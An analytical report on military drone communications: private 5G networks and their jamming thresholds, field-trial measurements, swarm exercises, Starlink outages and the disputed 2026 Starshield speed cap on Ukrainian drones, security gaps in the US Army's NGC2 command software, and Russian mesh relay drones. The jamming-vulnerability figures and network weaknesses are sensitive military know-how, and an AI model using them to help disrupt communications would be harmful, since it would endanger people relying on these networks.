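A drone's modem first scans for signals that the base station broadcasts at regular intervals. It sends back a short request, and the base station assigns it a time to transmit. The core network then sends a random number. The drone combines this number with a secret key on its SIM card and returns the result, and the core admits the drone if its own copy of the key produces the same result. The core has to prove its identity in a similar way, which makes it harder for an enemy to set up a false network.

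After that, the base station sets when each device may transmit and on which frequencies. The drone's pictures travel through the base station and the core to a server, which may be an edge computer in the same vehicle. Even a message to another drone 50 metres away normally takes this route.

A 5G base station can be mounted on a drone instead of a vehicle or mast. Wong (2026), in *SAF puts mobile anti-drone system and airborne 5G network to the test*, describes a drone that Singapore's armed forces tested in an exercise that October, which provides 5G coverage in a 400-metre area around it. A drone's radio horizon is usually tens of kilometres away, so the coverage is probably limited by the power and antenna that a small aircraft can carry and by the weak transmitters of the devices below. Telefónica's *5G communication bubbles for defence and mission-critical applications* reports a network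 aboard a much larger Spanish military aircraft in November 2025.

Network slicing can give urgent traffic priority by dividing one physical network into several virtual ones, each with its own rules. One slice might carry flight commands and another video. In March 2025, a slice stayed in use as it passed from one country's network to another's during a Nordic exercise, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Nokia, Telia and Finnish Defence Forces achieve world’s first cross-border 5G standalone*. Slicing does not add capacity, so if jamming slows the whole cell, one slice can keep its data rate only if another gets less capacity.

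The 5G standards also include direct links between devices, called sidelinks. The base station can assign channels for these links when the devices are within coverage, and otherwise the devices choose from a set stored in advance. Few commercial phones support sidelinks, however, so an army that buys ordinary 5G equipment may need separate mesh radios. In *5G at the Heart of Next-Generation Military Communications*, Lambert, who founded the French agency that runs mobile communications for the emergency services, recommends giving each drone a fallback plan that covers 5G, mesh radio and satellite links.

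### What happens when the core is lost

If the core fails, the base station may keep transmitting, but new devices cannot register and those already connected soon have nowhere to send their data. The same happens if the core is far away and the enemy cuts the connection to it.

A unit can avoid the second problem by bringing its own core. Computer Weekly's *Italian Navy sets sail with Ericsson 5G* describes an Italian Navy trial in which Ericsson installed a complete network, including the core, on the landing ship San Giorgio. Such a self-contained network, often called a bubble, keeps carrying local traffic when contact with headquarters fails. A backup core could protect the bubble, but only if the backup has an up-to-date list of devices and their keys. Each extra copy of the keys gives the enemy another chance to capture them.

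### What an enemy can still jam or locate

The uplink, from the devices to the base station, is usually easier to jam than the downlink, because a phone or drone transmits with much less power than a base station. *Practical Jamming of a Commercial 5G Radio System at 3.6 GHz* (Birutis and Mykkeltveit, 2022) tested this on a live cell at a Norwegian air station. The phone radiated at most 0.2 watts. The base station's antenna focused its signal into a beam that an antenna radiating equally in all directions would have needed about 6,300 watts to match.

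Without jamming, the phone sent 65 megabits a second. Under jamming, the system switched to slower but more robust ways of encoding the data, and the first three speed tests in one series of four succeeded. The fourth began with the fastest encoding, the phone had to resend up to 56% of its data blocks, and the 5G connection failed. Across all positions, the link failed once the jamming at the base station was about 5 decibels (three times) stronger than the phone's signal. Birutis and Mykkeltveit used the best speed test from each position, so an average user would have had trouble under weaker jamming. Their phone could also fall back on a 4G network, which a self-contained 5G bubble may not have.

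Michaelides, Lula and colleagues (2026), in *On the Resilience of 5G NR Against Jamming*, simulated many more settings than would be practical to test outdoors. 5G resisted jamming no better than 4G at the same frequency and bandwidth. Bandwidth made the largest difference, because jammers have to spread their power more thinly over a wider channel. With 12 weak jammers spread over three small cells, a 20-megahertz channel at 2.3 gigahertz lost about 45% of its packets, and a 400-megahertz channel at 26 gigahertz lost none. When the jammers were about 30 times stronger, only the widest channel still carried data, and it failed when they became about 30 times stronger again.

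Such wide channels exist only at high frequencies, where signals fade quickly and obstacles easily block them. By contrast, Birutis (2023), in *Coverage, range and capacity of a 5G radio system*, used field measurements of coverage to advise the Norwegian armed forces to use the lowest frequencies they could get, because these reach much further into forest. An army therefore has to choose between coverage and resistance to jamming, and a command post in a clearing may need a different band from a patrol among trees.

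A 5G base station is also hard to hide, because it broadcasts even when nobody is sending anything, and the enemy can locate it without reading any messages. Richardson (2025), in *C5ISR Center Enhances 5G Wireless Network Technology*, describes a US Army idea called "hiding in plain sight", in which soldiers use commercial networks they trust so that their signals blend in with civilian ones. Mike Piesen, who leads the centre's 5G work, warned that modified military signals stand out more as commercial ones become common. The idea suits a city better than an empty forest, where any 5G signal is conspicuous. Nokia (2025), working with Lockheed Martin and Verizon, demonstrated an Android device that switched between commercial 5G and a military signal designed to be hard to detect or jam, without interrupting the user's application.

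Neighbouring base stations also need closely matched clocks, which they often set by satellite navigation. Jamming GPS can therefore disrupt a 5G network even if the jammer does not transmit on the network's own frequencies. According to Critical Communications Review (2025), European companies demonstrated communication without satellite navigation at a German Army training centre in September 2025.

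### Measurements from the trials

The most detailed recent figures come from *Measurements of 5G Standalone Network* (Vylezich, Vrsecka and Mazalek, 2026), in which researchers at the Czech Republic's University of Defence tested whether a private 5G network could carry video from ground robots and drones. They put one tablet in a vehicle moving at up to 10 kilometres an hour and tried to send or receive 50 megabits a second. The network carried no other traffic, and nobody jammed it. They tested both TCP, which resends lost packets and slows down when the network is congested, and UDP, which does neither.

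| Direction and method | Mean data rate | Mean round-trip delay | Longest round-trip delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downlink, TCP | 50.0 Mbit/s | 18 ms | 205 ms |
| Uplink, TCP | 18.1 Mbit/s | 138 ms | 823 ms |
| Downlink, UDP | 46.4 Mbit/s | 67 ms | 579 ms |
| Uplink, UDP | 40.7 Mbit/s | 183 ms | 492 ms |

With UDP, packet errors averaged 6.5% on the downlink and reached 57% on the uplink, too many for ordinary video software to repair. Delays grew when the received signal fell to about a trillionth of a watt, and the connection eventually failed.

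The cell gave 80% of its capacity to the downlink, which suits a civilian network whose users mostly watch videos but not a surveillance drone, which mostly sends them. Much of the delay probably came from data queuing for the small uplink share, so a drone sending a single 5-megabit video might have done considerably better. In a second test, with 45% of the capacity for the uplink, the tablet achieved the full 50 megabits a second in both directions with delays of a few milliseconds. Vylezich and colleagues credit the new split, but the tablet was also indoors and stationary in that test, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the split and how much from standing still.

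Less has been published about larger trials. In the Italian Navy's trial in the Gulf of Taranto, two ships exchanged classified and unclassified data over 5G, including video from 12 uncrewed systems, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Ericsson, Leonardo and Italian Navy complete 5G Standalone maritime connectivity trial at*. This is good evidence that the ships' combat systems, encryption and 5G equipment can work together, but weak evidence about how many drones the network could support, because the load from 12 video streams depends on their quality.

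Lambert writes that at REPMUS, another naval exercise, which Portugal hosts every year, a mobile 5G bubble extended the range of uncrewed maritime systems from 10 to 30 kilometres between 2023 and 2025. By the radio-horizon formula, a boat with an antenna 2 metres above the water needs a base station antenna about 34 metres high to have a clear path over 30 kilometres. A ship's mast or a drone could carry an antenna at that height. Some of the gain may therefore come from the antenna's height, and a different radio at the same height might have brought a similar gain.

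NATO's large experiment, DiBaX, took place in Latvia in autumn 2025 with more than 300 technical participants. Drones flew across the Estonian-Latvian border, which tested permissions and the handover of control between countries, and teams fitted 5G kits to military vehicles for the first time in the series. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Improving Interoperability across Domains through Advanced Communications* (2025) reports many successes but no range, data rate or delay, and does not mention jamming of the network. In October 2026 Spain's armed forces linked counter-drone and air-defence systems by tactical 5G alone, replacing fixed cables. Telecompaper's *Ericsson connects counter-drone systems to tactical 5G network in Spain trial* attributes this account to the supplier. Without cables the systems are quicker to move, but their connection is now exposed to jamming.

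### One millisecond and seven nines

Some IoBT designs assume that 5G-linked drones will have a delay under 1 millisecond and 99.99999% reliability. These figures are targets for the "tactile internet", a proposed class of networks fast enough for people to feel what a distant machine touches. In the simulation of one such design, processing still took 106 milliseconds and the 5G link lost 18% of video frames.

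The timing of an ordinary 5G cell rules out the 1-millisecond target. In the Norwegian experiment, the base station and the phone took turns on one channel in a 2.5-millisecond cycle, with one main slot per cycle for the phone. A phone that just missed its slot had to wait more than 2 milliseconds to send. Engineers can configure a cell to offer more frequent slots, but this reduces capacity. In the Czech test, the best outdoor average for the round trip was 18 milliseconds, and the uplink averages were more than a hundred times the target.

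A reliability of 99.99999% allows about three seconds of outage a year. No short trial could confirm it. To show with 95% confidence that a network loses at most one packet in ten million, researchers would need to send about 30 million packets without losing any. Vylezich and colleagues sent one test message a second for 15 minutes, about 900 in all. At that rate, sending 30 million would take almost a year.

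### Functions promised for 6G

Since 6G has no finished standard, outdoor tests of its promised functions use 5G equipment. One of these functions is sensing, in which a base station also works as a radar. Its signal bounces off a drone, and the echo's delay gives the drone's distance, while the shift in frequency gives its speed towards or away from the station. Several base stations together can locate the drone in three dimensions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Military explores commercial 5G networks for enemy drone defense*, the military has tested this idea in field trials in Latvia, with a system built by AI agents that uses commercial 5G networks against enemy drones.

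The other function tested outdoors is a direct connection to satellites that act as base stations. Lambert writes that Telefónica tested such a connection aboard a NATO naval vessel in 2025. Both functions are still under development. A European project led by Saab, with a budget of about €38 million, includes satellite links, positioning and networks that act as sensors. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute in the project, lists robustness against jamming and spoofing among its tasks.

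Automatic detection of jamming is less advanced. *Jamming Detection in 5G/6G Networks* (2026) describes a detector that its developers tested on laboratory equipment imitating a phone, a cell and the radio path between them. They gradually added random noise instead of using a jammer. This made the test repeatable, but the noise did not react to the radios as a real jammer might.

### Swarm exercises

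The clearest numbers for swarms come from older American experiments. In October 2016, three US Navy fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over California, and the drones flew in formation and adjusted to one another without a leader. In a 2021 test for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a team led by Raytheon BBN had one operator direct 130 real vehicles and 30 simulated ones. One person can manage that many only by assigning tasks, such as searching a building, to groups of vehicles and leaving the steering to software. These results are weak evidence of how well an operator could control a swarm under attack, since someone who can supervise a hundred working drones may not be able to sort out twenty that have lost contact.

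More recent exercises are closer to military use, but it is harder to tell how much the drones coordinated. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) reports a live-fire demonstration in November that combined coordinated drone strikes with uncrewed ground vehicles and existing missile systems. The Army wanted to compare options for future units. In July, nearly 10,000 troops from five countries tested more than 90 technologies in the Mojave Desert, including drones and electronic warfare equipment (Hürriyet Daily News, *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*).

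The REPMUS exercise in 2025 involved 24 nations and about 300 uncrewed platforms, according to the European Defence Agency's *EDA, NATO enable real-world testing of unmanned systems* (2025). That figure is the total for the event, not the size of a swarm. Defense-Aerospace's *European Navies Test Undersea Drone Technology in REPMUS and Dynamic Messenger Trials* describes one scenario in which allied uncrewed boats imitated a swarm attack on a harbour and American operators sent other uncrewed boats to break it up. This does not by itself show that the attacking boats coordinated with one another, because such a scenario can train the defenders even if people steer every attacking boat.

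In September 2026, the US Navy tested Collaborative Autonomy Mission Planning, a feature for planning the missions of autonomous aircraft (Ceder, 2026, *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning*). At a sea range in California, Navy staff planned what an aircraft would do and when, then sent the plan to an MQ-20 Avenger standing in for future autonomous aircraft. The Avenger carried out the plan. The programme's manager said the feature could connect the way operators plan missions today with the way autonomous aircraft will fly them.

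An aircraft that carries its plan on board can continue if the link fails, which matters to a service that has lost its Starlink connection during tests of uncrewed boats. But the plan becomes outdated as the situation changes. A harder test would cut the link halfway through, move the target and add a second aircraft with a newer version of the plan.

In Germany, the Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits is working on drones that coordinate without a central controller, for civilian uses such as inspecting offshore wind farms and searching for survivors after disasters. Fraunhofer's *Innovation From Above* (2026) explains that operators have generally controlled groups of drones centrally over mobile networks, and that a mesh network would be more flexible and less vulnerable to interference. However, designers of civilian systems have less reason to prepare for a captured drone that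 sends false messages to its neighbours.

### Why realistic jamming is hard to arrange

Radio signals from a field trial can travel far beyond the test range. By the radio-horizon formula, an airliner at 10,000 metres can be in the line of sight of a jammer on the ground more than 400 kilometres away. Satellite navigation signals are so weak when they reach a receiver that even distant interference can disrupt them. In the United States, a military test that interferes with GPS or communications must follow the Defense Department's radio spectrum rules and go through an approval process at the aviation and communications regulators.

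Michaelides and colleagues list further obstacles for researchers. Licences are expensive and usually cover only certain frequencies, and a professional 5G network is costly to build. Some countries forbid deliberate jamming even for research, and a stray signal could disrupt emergency services. Outdoor conditions change from minute to minute, so two radios tested one after the other may not face the same interference.

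In June 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, hosted five companies at a remote range in Alaska, where they flew drones and tested radios against simulated enemy jamming. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) reports that most of the companies had never flown their systems outside a laboratory. Several at first had trouble following routes and tracking targets, partly because of the jamming and partly because the technology was less mature than expected. Some improved over the four days.

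The unit wanted small companies to have this kind of access regularly, with engineers working beside soldiers in the field. That summer it set up the Range Strike Group, whose early tasks included identifying the rules that slow down jamming tests, recommending changes and finding the offices able to make them. A separate competition, Project G.I., was for drones ready to help small units with poor or disrupted communications. Selected companies would demonstrate their drones with military operators, and some could then win funding or contracts.

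Norway's Jammertest shows that regular open-air tests are possible when the authorities cooperate. Several Norwegian agencies run it every September around a village on the northern island of Andøya, mainly to test satellite navigation. The 2025 event drew 360 engineers from 120 companies and 21 countries, according to FFI's *The invisible war*. Participants can test receivers against real jamming and spoofing, but the organisers, unlike an enemy, announce the programme and do not try to destroy drones.

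### What a scripted trial can show

In a scripted trial, the organisers decide beforehand what will happen and roughly when. Such a trial is enough to test whether systems are compatible. If the encryption and 5G equipment on two ships exchange data once, the ships' systems can be connected, and the engineers have fixed whatever prevented it before.

Measuring a swarm's reliability takes many attempts. If a swarm completes a task five times out of five, then at the usual 95% confidence level its true failure rate could be as high as 45%. Thirty successes in a row would lower that limit to about 10%, but only for the conditions of the trial. Organisers seldom disclose how many rehearsals failed, and suppliers seeking contracts have little reason to do so.

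Trials are often more informative when equipment fails. The Alaska trial exposed specific faults for the companies to repair overnight, and the Norwegian jamming experiment showed the point at which the link broke. The organisers of both wanted to expose the equipment's weaknesses, which is harder to do at an event meant to impress ministers or allies.

Organisers could make exercises more like war by giving a separate team a jammer and a goal, without telling the drone operators when or where that team will act. The organisers could then publish how often the drones lost contact and how long they took to recover.

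## Incident reports and audits of lost links and insecure software

Organisers of military exercises seldom publish their failures, but some become public when journalists obtain internal documents, soldiers complain that equipment has stopped working, or auditors report to lawmakers. Several of the best-documented recent cases involving drone networks concern Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, and another concerns a US Army command system.

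### Too many boats on one link

In April 2025 the US Navy ran a series of tests in California with uncrewed boats and flying drones connected through Starlink. *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Marine Link, describes the results, drawing on internal Navy documents. Starlink struggled to provide a solid connection because controlling several vehicles at once used so much data. A Navy safety report concluded that relying on Starlink had "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load".

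This kind of failure is an overload. Messages wait in a queue when they arrive faster than the link can send them, and the wait grows sharply as the link fills up. If messages arrive at random, the average delay is roughly

delay = sending time ÷ (1 − load)

where load is the share of the link's capacity in use. Suppose a message takes 10 milliseconds to send on an empty link and each boat uses 9% of the capacity. With five boats the average delay is about 18 milliseconds. With ten it is 100 milliseconds, the whole of the military benchmark that Al-Kamali and colleagues give. An eleventh boat raises it to a full second, and with a twelfth the queue grows until the software discards messages. A successful trial with five boats would give little warning of this.

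These numbers are only illustrative. The published account does not include how many vehicles the Navy connected, how much data each one used or which part of the connection filled up. Terminals in the same area share a satellite's capacity, so a link can become crowded even if every boat has its own terminal.

The Navy could relieve an overload by processing video on the boats or by giving steering commands priority over pictures. Changing supplier might not have been enough, because the safety report also described problems with Silvus radios and a Viasat network system.

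### An hour without contact

In August 2025, a global Starlink outage affected millions of users and cut contact with about two dozen uncrewed Navy boats off the California coast. The boats bobbed in the water for almost an hour while the Navy halted operations. The Navy needed a second connection that did not depend on Starlink, since sending less data would not have helped while the network was down.

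The spare boats didn't help either, because one failure cut off all of them, as in the earlier example of two relay chains and one jammer. A 99.99% availability target allows about 53 minutes of outage a year, and this incident used up roughly all of it.

Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours on 24 July 2025. SpaceX attributed the outage to internal software that runs the core of the network. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces said the service was down along the entire front. Starlink has close to 10,000 satellites, which makes it hard for an enemy to destroy, but that number offers little protection against a fault in software they all depend on.

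In the weeks before the August outage, the connection was also intermittent during another series of Navy tests, and the causes were not immediately clear. Such faults can be harder to plan for than a complete outage because the operator does not know whether to wait, send less data or switch to another radio.

The Navy and SpaceX did not respond to Reuters. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said the department uses "multiple, robust, resilient systems" for its broad network. These boats evidently had no backup that could keep the test going, though her statement may be true of the department as a whole. Bryan Clark, a specialist in autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, argued that Starlink's low price and wide coverage outweigh the risk of an outage in a future operation. His argument is reasonable for random faults, which usually won't happen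 at the worst moment, but less convincing for a link that someone can cut on purpose.

### How the owner can withdraw a link

SpaceX needs a Starlink terminal's identity and approximate location to provide service. It can therefore refuse service to a particular terminal, or to every terminal in a given area or moving above a given speed. Defences against jamming, such as spread spectrum and shorter hops, do not help when SpaceX refuses service.

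Ukraine benefited from this power in February 2026. Russian units had been using Starlink terminals obtained through intermediaries, and Ukrainian officials had found some on attack drones. With a satellite link, a Russian operator could steer a drone by live video far beyond the range of ordinary ground radios. At Ukraine's request, SpaceX first limited the speed at which terminals would work. Ukraine then drew up a register of approved terminals, and SpaceX blocked the others in the country. Musk wrote on 1 February that the steps against unauthorised Russian use seemed to have worked.

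Ukrainian officials reported that many Russian units lost their connections. This claim comes from one side of the war, but it is consistent with Russia's turn to mesh radios for its drones. Because of the block, Ukrainians also had to register their own terminals to keep them working.

An audit of terminals that USAID, the US government's aid agency, had delivered to Ukraine shows why a register was necessary. The agency's inspector general examined about 5,000 of them in August 2025 and found that nearly half of the active ones were in regions that Russia wholly or partly occupied. Those regions include towns that Ukraine holds, so Russian soldiers did not necessarily have the terminals. But the agency had no good way to tell who was using a terminal after handing it over.

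### The limits on Ukraine's drones

Eight months later, on the night of 13–14 October 2026, Ukrainian operators found that terminals on fast drones were losing their connections. According to Ukrainian officials, the terminals used Starshield, a version of Starlink that SpaceX developed for governments, mainly the US Defense Department. Starshield runs over the Starlink satellites. The limit was on how fast the terminal could move, not on how much data it could send.

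Ukraine's forces had no advance notice of SpaceX's speed curbs, according to NV's *What SpaceX speed curbs mean for Ukrainian middle strikes* (2026), and some units cancelled missions. That afternoon, NV's *Ukraine's Defense Ministry contacts U.S., SpaceX and NATO partners over Starlink restrictions* (2026) reported that the ministry had contacted the United States, SpaceX and NATO partners while units checked and used backup channels.

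The speed threshold was uncertain at first. Most accounts put it at about 160 kilometres an hour, but *Starlink limit hits Ukraine's drones. The battlefield depends on SpaceX* (Marszałkowski, 2026) mentions unconfirmed reports of lost links at only 60 to 70. Pilots told NV of interruptions lasting 10 to 20 seconds at 110 to 120 kilometres an hour. *Обмеження Starshield і Starlink для України* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary from h.ua, reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky later gave a range of 130 to 161 for different parts of the front. Some of the lower figures may come from jamming or ordinary faults that operators noticed only because they were looking for a cause.

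On 15 October a source in Ukraine's defence ministry said that Starshield was working on the move again. Meduza's *Starlink service for Ukraine's military fully resumes* (2026) reported this as a full recovery, but a person in the ministry told Reuters the same day that terminals still worked only at speeds up to 160 kilometres an hour. The two ministry statements could both be accurate, since a terminal can work on a moving drone and still have a speed limit.

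The first cap lasted ten days, according to *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* (Zoria, 2026). On 24 October, *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (Silverman, 2026) reported Zelensky's announcement that the service had returned to the speeds Ukraine needed. By 12 November the limit was back. In *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026), a senior member of the Ukrainian military said that by late November the limit applied only over occupied parts of Ukraine. *'I haven't heard that'* (Heins, 2026) had described effects along the front line as well. The cap was still in place on 2 December.

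### What the cap did to different drones

The cap's effect depended on how each drone communicated and how fast it flew. An officer of the Azov brigade told NV that fixed positions had noticed no change and that his unit was working around a slight loss of tempo. Pilots of small quadcopters, who steer them by ordinary radio, had no trouble. Cook (2026) writes in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* that Ukrainian forces mostly use Starlink for communication and data transfer, not to guide strikes.

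Medium-range strike drones suffered most directly. Ukraine uses them against depots, radars and command posts up to about 200 kilometres behind the front. Some have to accelerate quickly at launch, so an unstable link can prevent them from taking off. The cap also forced some of Ukraine's most-used drones to fly at half their previous speed. A 200-kilometre flight that had taken about 38 minutes then took 75, which gave Russian air defences twice as long to shoot the drone down. If the pilot flew faster and lost the link, the drone could stay on course but the pilot could not steer it. At 110 to 120 kilometres an hour, it would travel about 300 to 670 metres during a gap of 10 to 20 seconds.

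Another member of the Ukrainian military told Myronyshena that some missions lost extremely large numbers of drones and that commanders cancelled others. The source said the affected drones included the FP-2, which can carry 200 kilograms and fly up to 700 kilometres. In October, Andrii Biletskyi, commander of Ukraine's Third Army Corps, had said the changes affected military operations only briefly and were harder on civilians. The two accounts describe different weeks and probably different equipment, so they do not contradict each other. Neither source gave the number of drones sent or lost.

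The effect on air defence is harder to judge. Zelensky said that interceptor drones lost contact above 100 miles an hour and so could not catch Russia's jet-powered attack drones, which were reaching electrical substations. But Ukraine's prime minister said Russia was on course to launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November, 12 times as many as in August, so it would probably have hit more substations even if the interceptors had kept their satellite links.

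It is also unclear where the interceptors were flying. If the cap applied only over occupied territory, an interceptor near a substation in Kyiv should have worked normally. *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reports Zelensky as saying that the cap over occupied land stopped interceptors from catching the jets. This makes sense if Ukraine wanted to shoot the jets down before they crossed the front. Otherwise the cap must have covered a larger area than Myronyshena's source believed.

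### Who ordered it

The strongest evidence of a deliberate order is a Reuters report of 15 October, published in The Straits Times as *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). Two US officials and a Western official said Defense Department leaders had received a message that Ukraine's Starshield service needed to be slowed, and that the order came from inside the White House. They did not say who gave it or who carried it out. A senior Ukrainian official said Washington had told Kyiv the same thing by telephone. All four spoke anonymously.

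The public statements are hard to reconcile. Stanciuc (2026), in *'We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor'*, already described conflicting accounts on 17 October, and more followed. h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield for Ukraine, sources say* (2026) includes an early White House explanation.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Explanation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October | Elon Musk | The US government owns and controls Starshield, so the military or the president decides any limits | The Straits Times |
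| By 16 October | White House | A technical malfunction caused the disruption | h.ua |
| 17 October | Marco Rubio, US secretary of state | Ukraine's terminals did not have the Starshield package at the time | h.ua |
| 18 October | Volodymyr Zelensky | The US government gave the instruction and SpaceX carried it out | Silverman |
| 20 October | Pete Hegseth, US defense secretary | Washington gave no order, and the provider may make such decisions under its terms | h.ua |
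| 24 October | Elon Musk | Ukraine broke the terms of civilian Starlink by using it for offensive strikes, and SpaceX closed the "loophole" | Silverman |
| Mid-November | SpaceX, according to Zelensky | There were no restrictions, only a technical issue | Cook |

Much of the disagreement depends on which service the affected terminals were using. If it was Starshield, then by Musk's own account the US government was responsible. If it was civilian Starlink, SpaceX could have been enforcing its terms, under which the service is not intended for use with weapons. Scripps News' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026) reports that Ukrainian officials dispute that their military broke those terms. Ukraine uses both services, so SpaceX might also have restricted one while somebody else limited the other. The registration records and settings of a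 few affected terminals would do much to resolve the disagreement.

A malfunction seems the least likely explanation. The limit of 161 kilometres an hour is 100 miles an hour, a round number that a person might choose for a rule. The limit disappeared, then returned in November, and Ukrainian soldiers said it followed the boundary of occupied territory. A mistaken setting could explain the first night, but it could hardly explain all of these details.

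The motive for the rule is less certain than its existence. On 9 October, US envoys told Ukrainian officials that Washington was frustrated by strikes on Russian oil refineries. The second cap coincided with talks with Russia in Abu Dhabi on 10–11 November, and senior Ukrainian officials told the Financial Times that the United States may have used it to pressure Kyiv, according to NV's *U.S. still claims ignorance on who limited Ukraine's access to Starshield* (2026). The timing is weak evidence of intent, particularly in a year with so many negotiations. When reporters asked President Donald Trump about the restrictions on 16 November, he said he hadn't heard of them. Nine days later, Ukraine's envoy in Washington complained that nobody involved could say who had made the decision. By early December, NATO could not determine who had made it either, and Musk maintained that he had restricted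 only Starlink.

### Depending on one supplier

A satellite network's availability figure does not capture the risk that its owner or a government will withdraw service. Engineers can estimate how often the network breaks down from its past performance, but that record is little help in predicting when someone will decide to withdraw it. Such a decision is also more likely during a major offensive or a tense negotiation, when an army needs the link most. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had switched off Starlink for Ukrainian troops as they were trying to retake territory. In 2024 a US congressman raised concerns that SpaceX was withholding service from American forces in Taiwan, which the company disputed.

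Paying for the service gives a government some influence over it. European governments bought many of Ukraine's subscriptions, and the defence analyst Oleh Katkov argued in NV that SpaceX would listen to them more readily than to Kyiv. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, publicly asked Musk whether he was using his products for political purposes again, and reminded him that his European customers were watching. *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine's Starlink outage, experts say* (Tucker, 2026) quotes another ally as saying, "We naturally insist that it works if we're paying for it." But the cap returned about two weeks after that article appeared, so any influence the customers had was not enough to prevent it.

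Musk wrote in October that Ukraine's front line would collapse immediately if Starlink were turned off, and added that this was a statement of fact and not a threat. Nobody has tested the claim. The speed cap offers little evidence about the effects of a full shutoff, because most of Ukraine's terminals, including those at fixed positions, kept working throughout.

By December Ukraine was finding ways around the limits, and NATO allies wanted their own satellite systems, according to Tucker and Lawrence (2026) in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*. A second supplier protects against an outage if its software and satellites are separate, but it protects against a political decision only if it also answers to a different government. A single instruction from Washington might stop two American networks. A European network would avoid that problem, although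 Ukraine would then depend on European politics.

A force can also rely less on satellites by using mesh radios, local 5G networks or drones that can finish a task alone. But satellites are hard to replace for Ukraine's medium-range strikes, because the drones fly far beyond the radio horizon of any ground antenna.

### Security faults in the Army's command software

A working link can still deliver information to the wrong people. The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control prototype, NGC2, connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, so it does roughly the job of the command post in the earlier truck example. In July 2025 the Army awarded the defence technology company Anduril a contract worth about $100 million to develop the prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft.

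In a memo dated 5 September 2025, which Reuters reported that October, the Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, said the Army should treat the system as "very high risk". He warned that an enemy could probably gain lasting access without being noticed. He wrote that the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure.

The first part concerned permissions. Any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, whatever their clearance or need for the information. In a well-designed system, a soldier who requests a drone's pictures of one road could not also read the division's plans. Without that separation, an enemy who captures one soldier's device or password may get everything the system holds.

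The system also kept no log of what users did, so the Army would have had no record to help it identify anyone who opened or misused secret files. Intrusion detection of the kind Khanfor and colleagues recommend for drones would also have had no log to examine.

The platform also hosted applications from other companies that had not passed an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities that the Army still had to assess. These larger counts are less alarming than they look, because many flaws found by code checks turn out to be harmless or impossible to reach from outside. The missing permissions and logs were weaknesses in the design of the whole platform, and an attacker could have exploited them without finding a subtle flaw in the code.

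Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing such vulnerabilities. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, which is compatible with the memo's criticism of other companies' software running on the system.

The Army's reply is partly convincing. Early assessments are meant to find faults in prototypes, and permissions and logs are well-understood features that a competent team can add. But confirming that the faults are gone requires a second assessment, ideally by testers who try to break in, and the public has only statements from the Army and the companies that built the system.

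### Audits and the missing failure rates

Past audits give some reason to ask for such a retest. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's own security tests of weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. Testers had routinely found vulnerabilities that could disrupt a mission. One two-person team took an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to gain full control of it. In another case, developers had fixed only one of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment. These findings are old and don't show that NGC2 has the same problems, but they do show that vulnerabilities can remain unfixed after testers identify them.

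The Pentagon has since reduced its capacity for independent checks. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing from 94 people to 46, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere in the department. The armed services still test their own equipment, but each has an interest in the success of programmes it chose and paid for.

News reports cannot replace this testing because they rarely include how often the equipment worked. Reuters obtained Navy documents describing three disruptions or series of disruptions in 2025, but no newspaper would have reported on a test in which two dozen boats stayed connected. The Navy's satellite link was a serious liability if it ran ten comparable tests that year, but Clark's case for accepting the risk looks much better if it ran 300.

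The selection can also make a system look better than it is. Companies and armies have reasons to keep faults secret, and some faults leave no trace. Before the Army added logging to NGC2, for example, a lack of recorded break-ins would have been little evidence that none had occurred. In Ukraine, soldiers can tell reporters about a satellite cap within hours, but they have less reason to discuss a weakness in their own software that Russia has not yet noticed.

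An official investigation could establish more than the press has about the Starshield dispute. In October, nine US senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to examine whether actions by the Defense Department or its contractors had contributed to the disruption. An inspector general can demand contracts, messages and technical records, which could show who set the speed limit, which terminals it covered and when it applied. Ukrainian flight logs could then show how many drones were lost because of it.

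## Relay networks observed in Russian long-range drones

After SpaceX blocked unregistered Starlink terminals in February 2026, Russia needed another way to steer drones deep inside Ukraine. It turned to mesh radio, which passes signals along a chain of relays and which it had been testing for more than a year. By September it was releasing live video from attack drones over Kyiv. Researchers had mostly studied such relay chains in formulas and simulations, but Russia's had to work while Ukraine shot at the relays.

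### From preset coordinates to live control

The Geran is Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136, a drone that flies hundreds of kilometres and explodes on impact. Many writers still call it a Shahed. Some newer models, including the Geran-5, have jet engines. The Gerbera is a much cheaper foam drone that looks similar on radar, so it can draw Ukrainian fire away from the Gerans.

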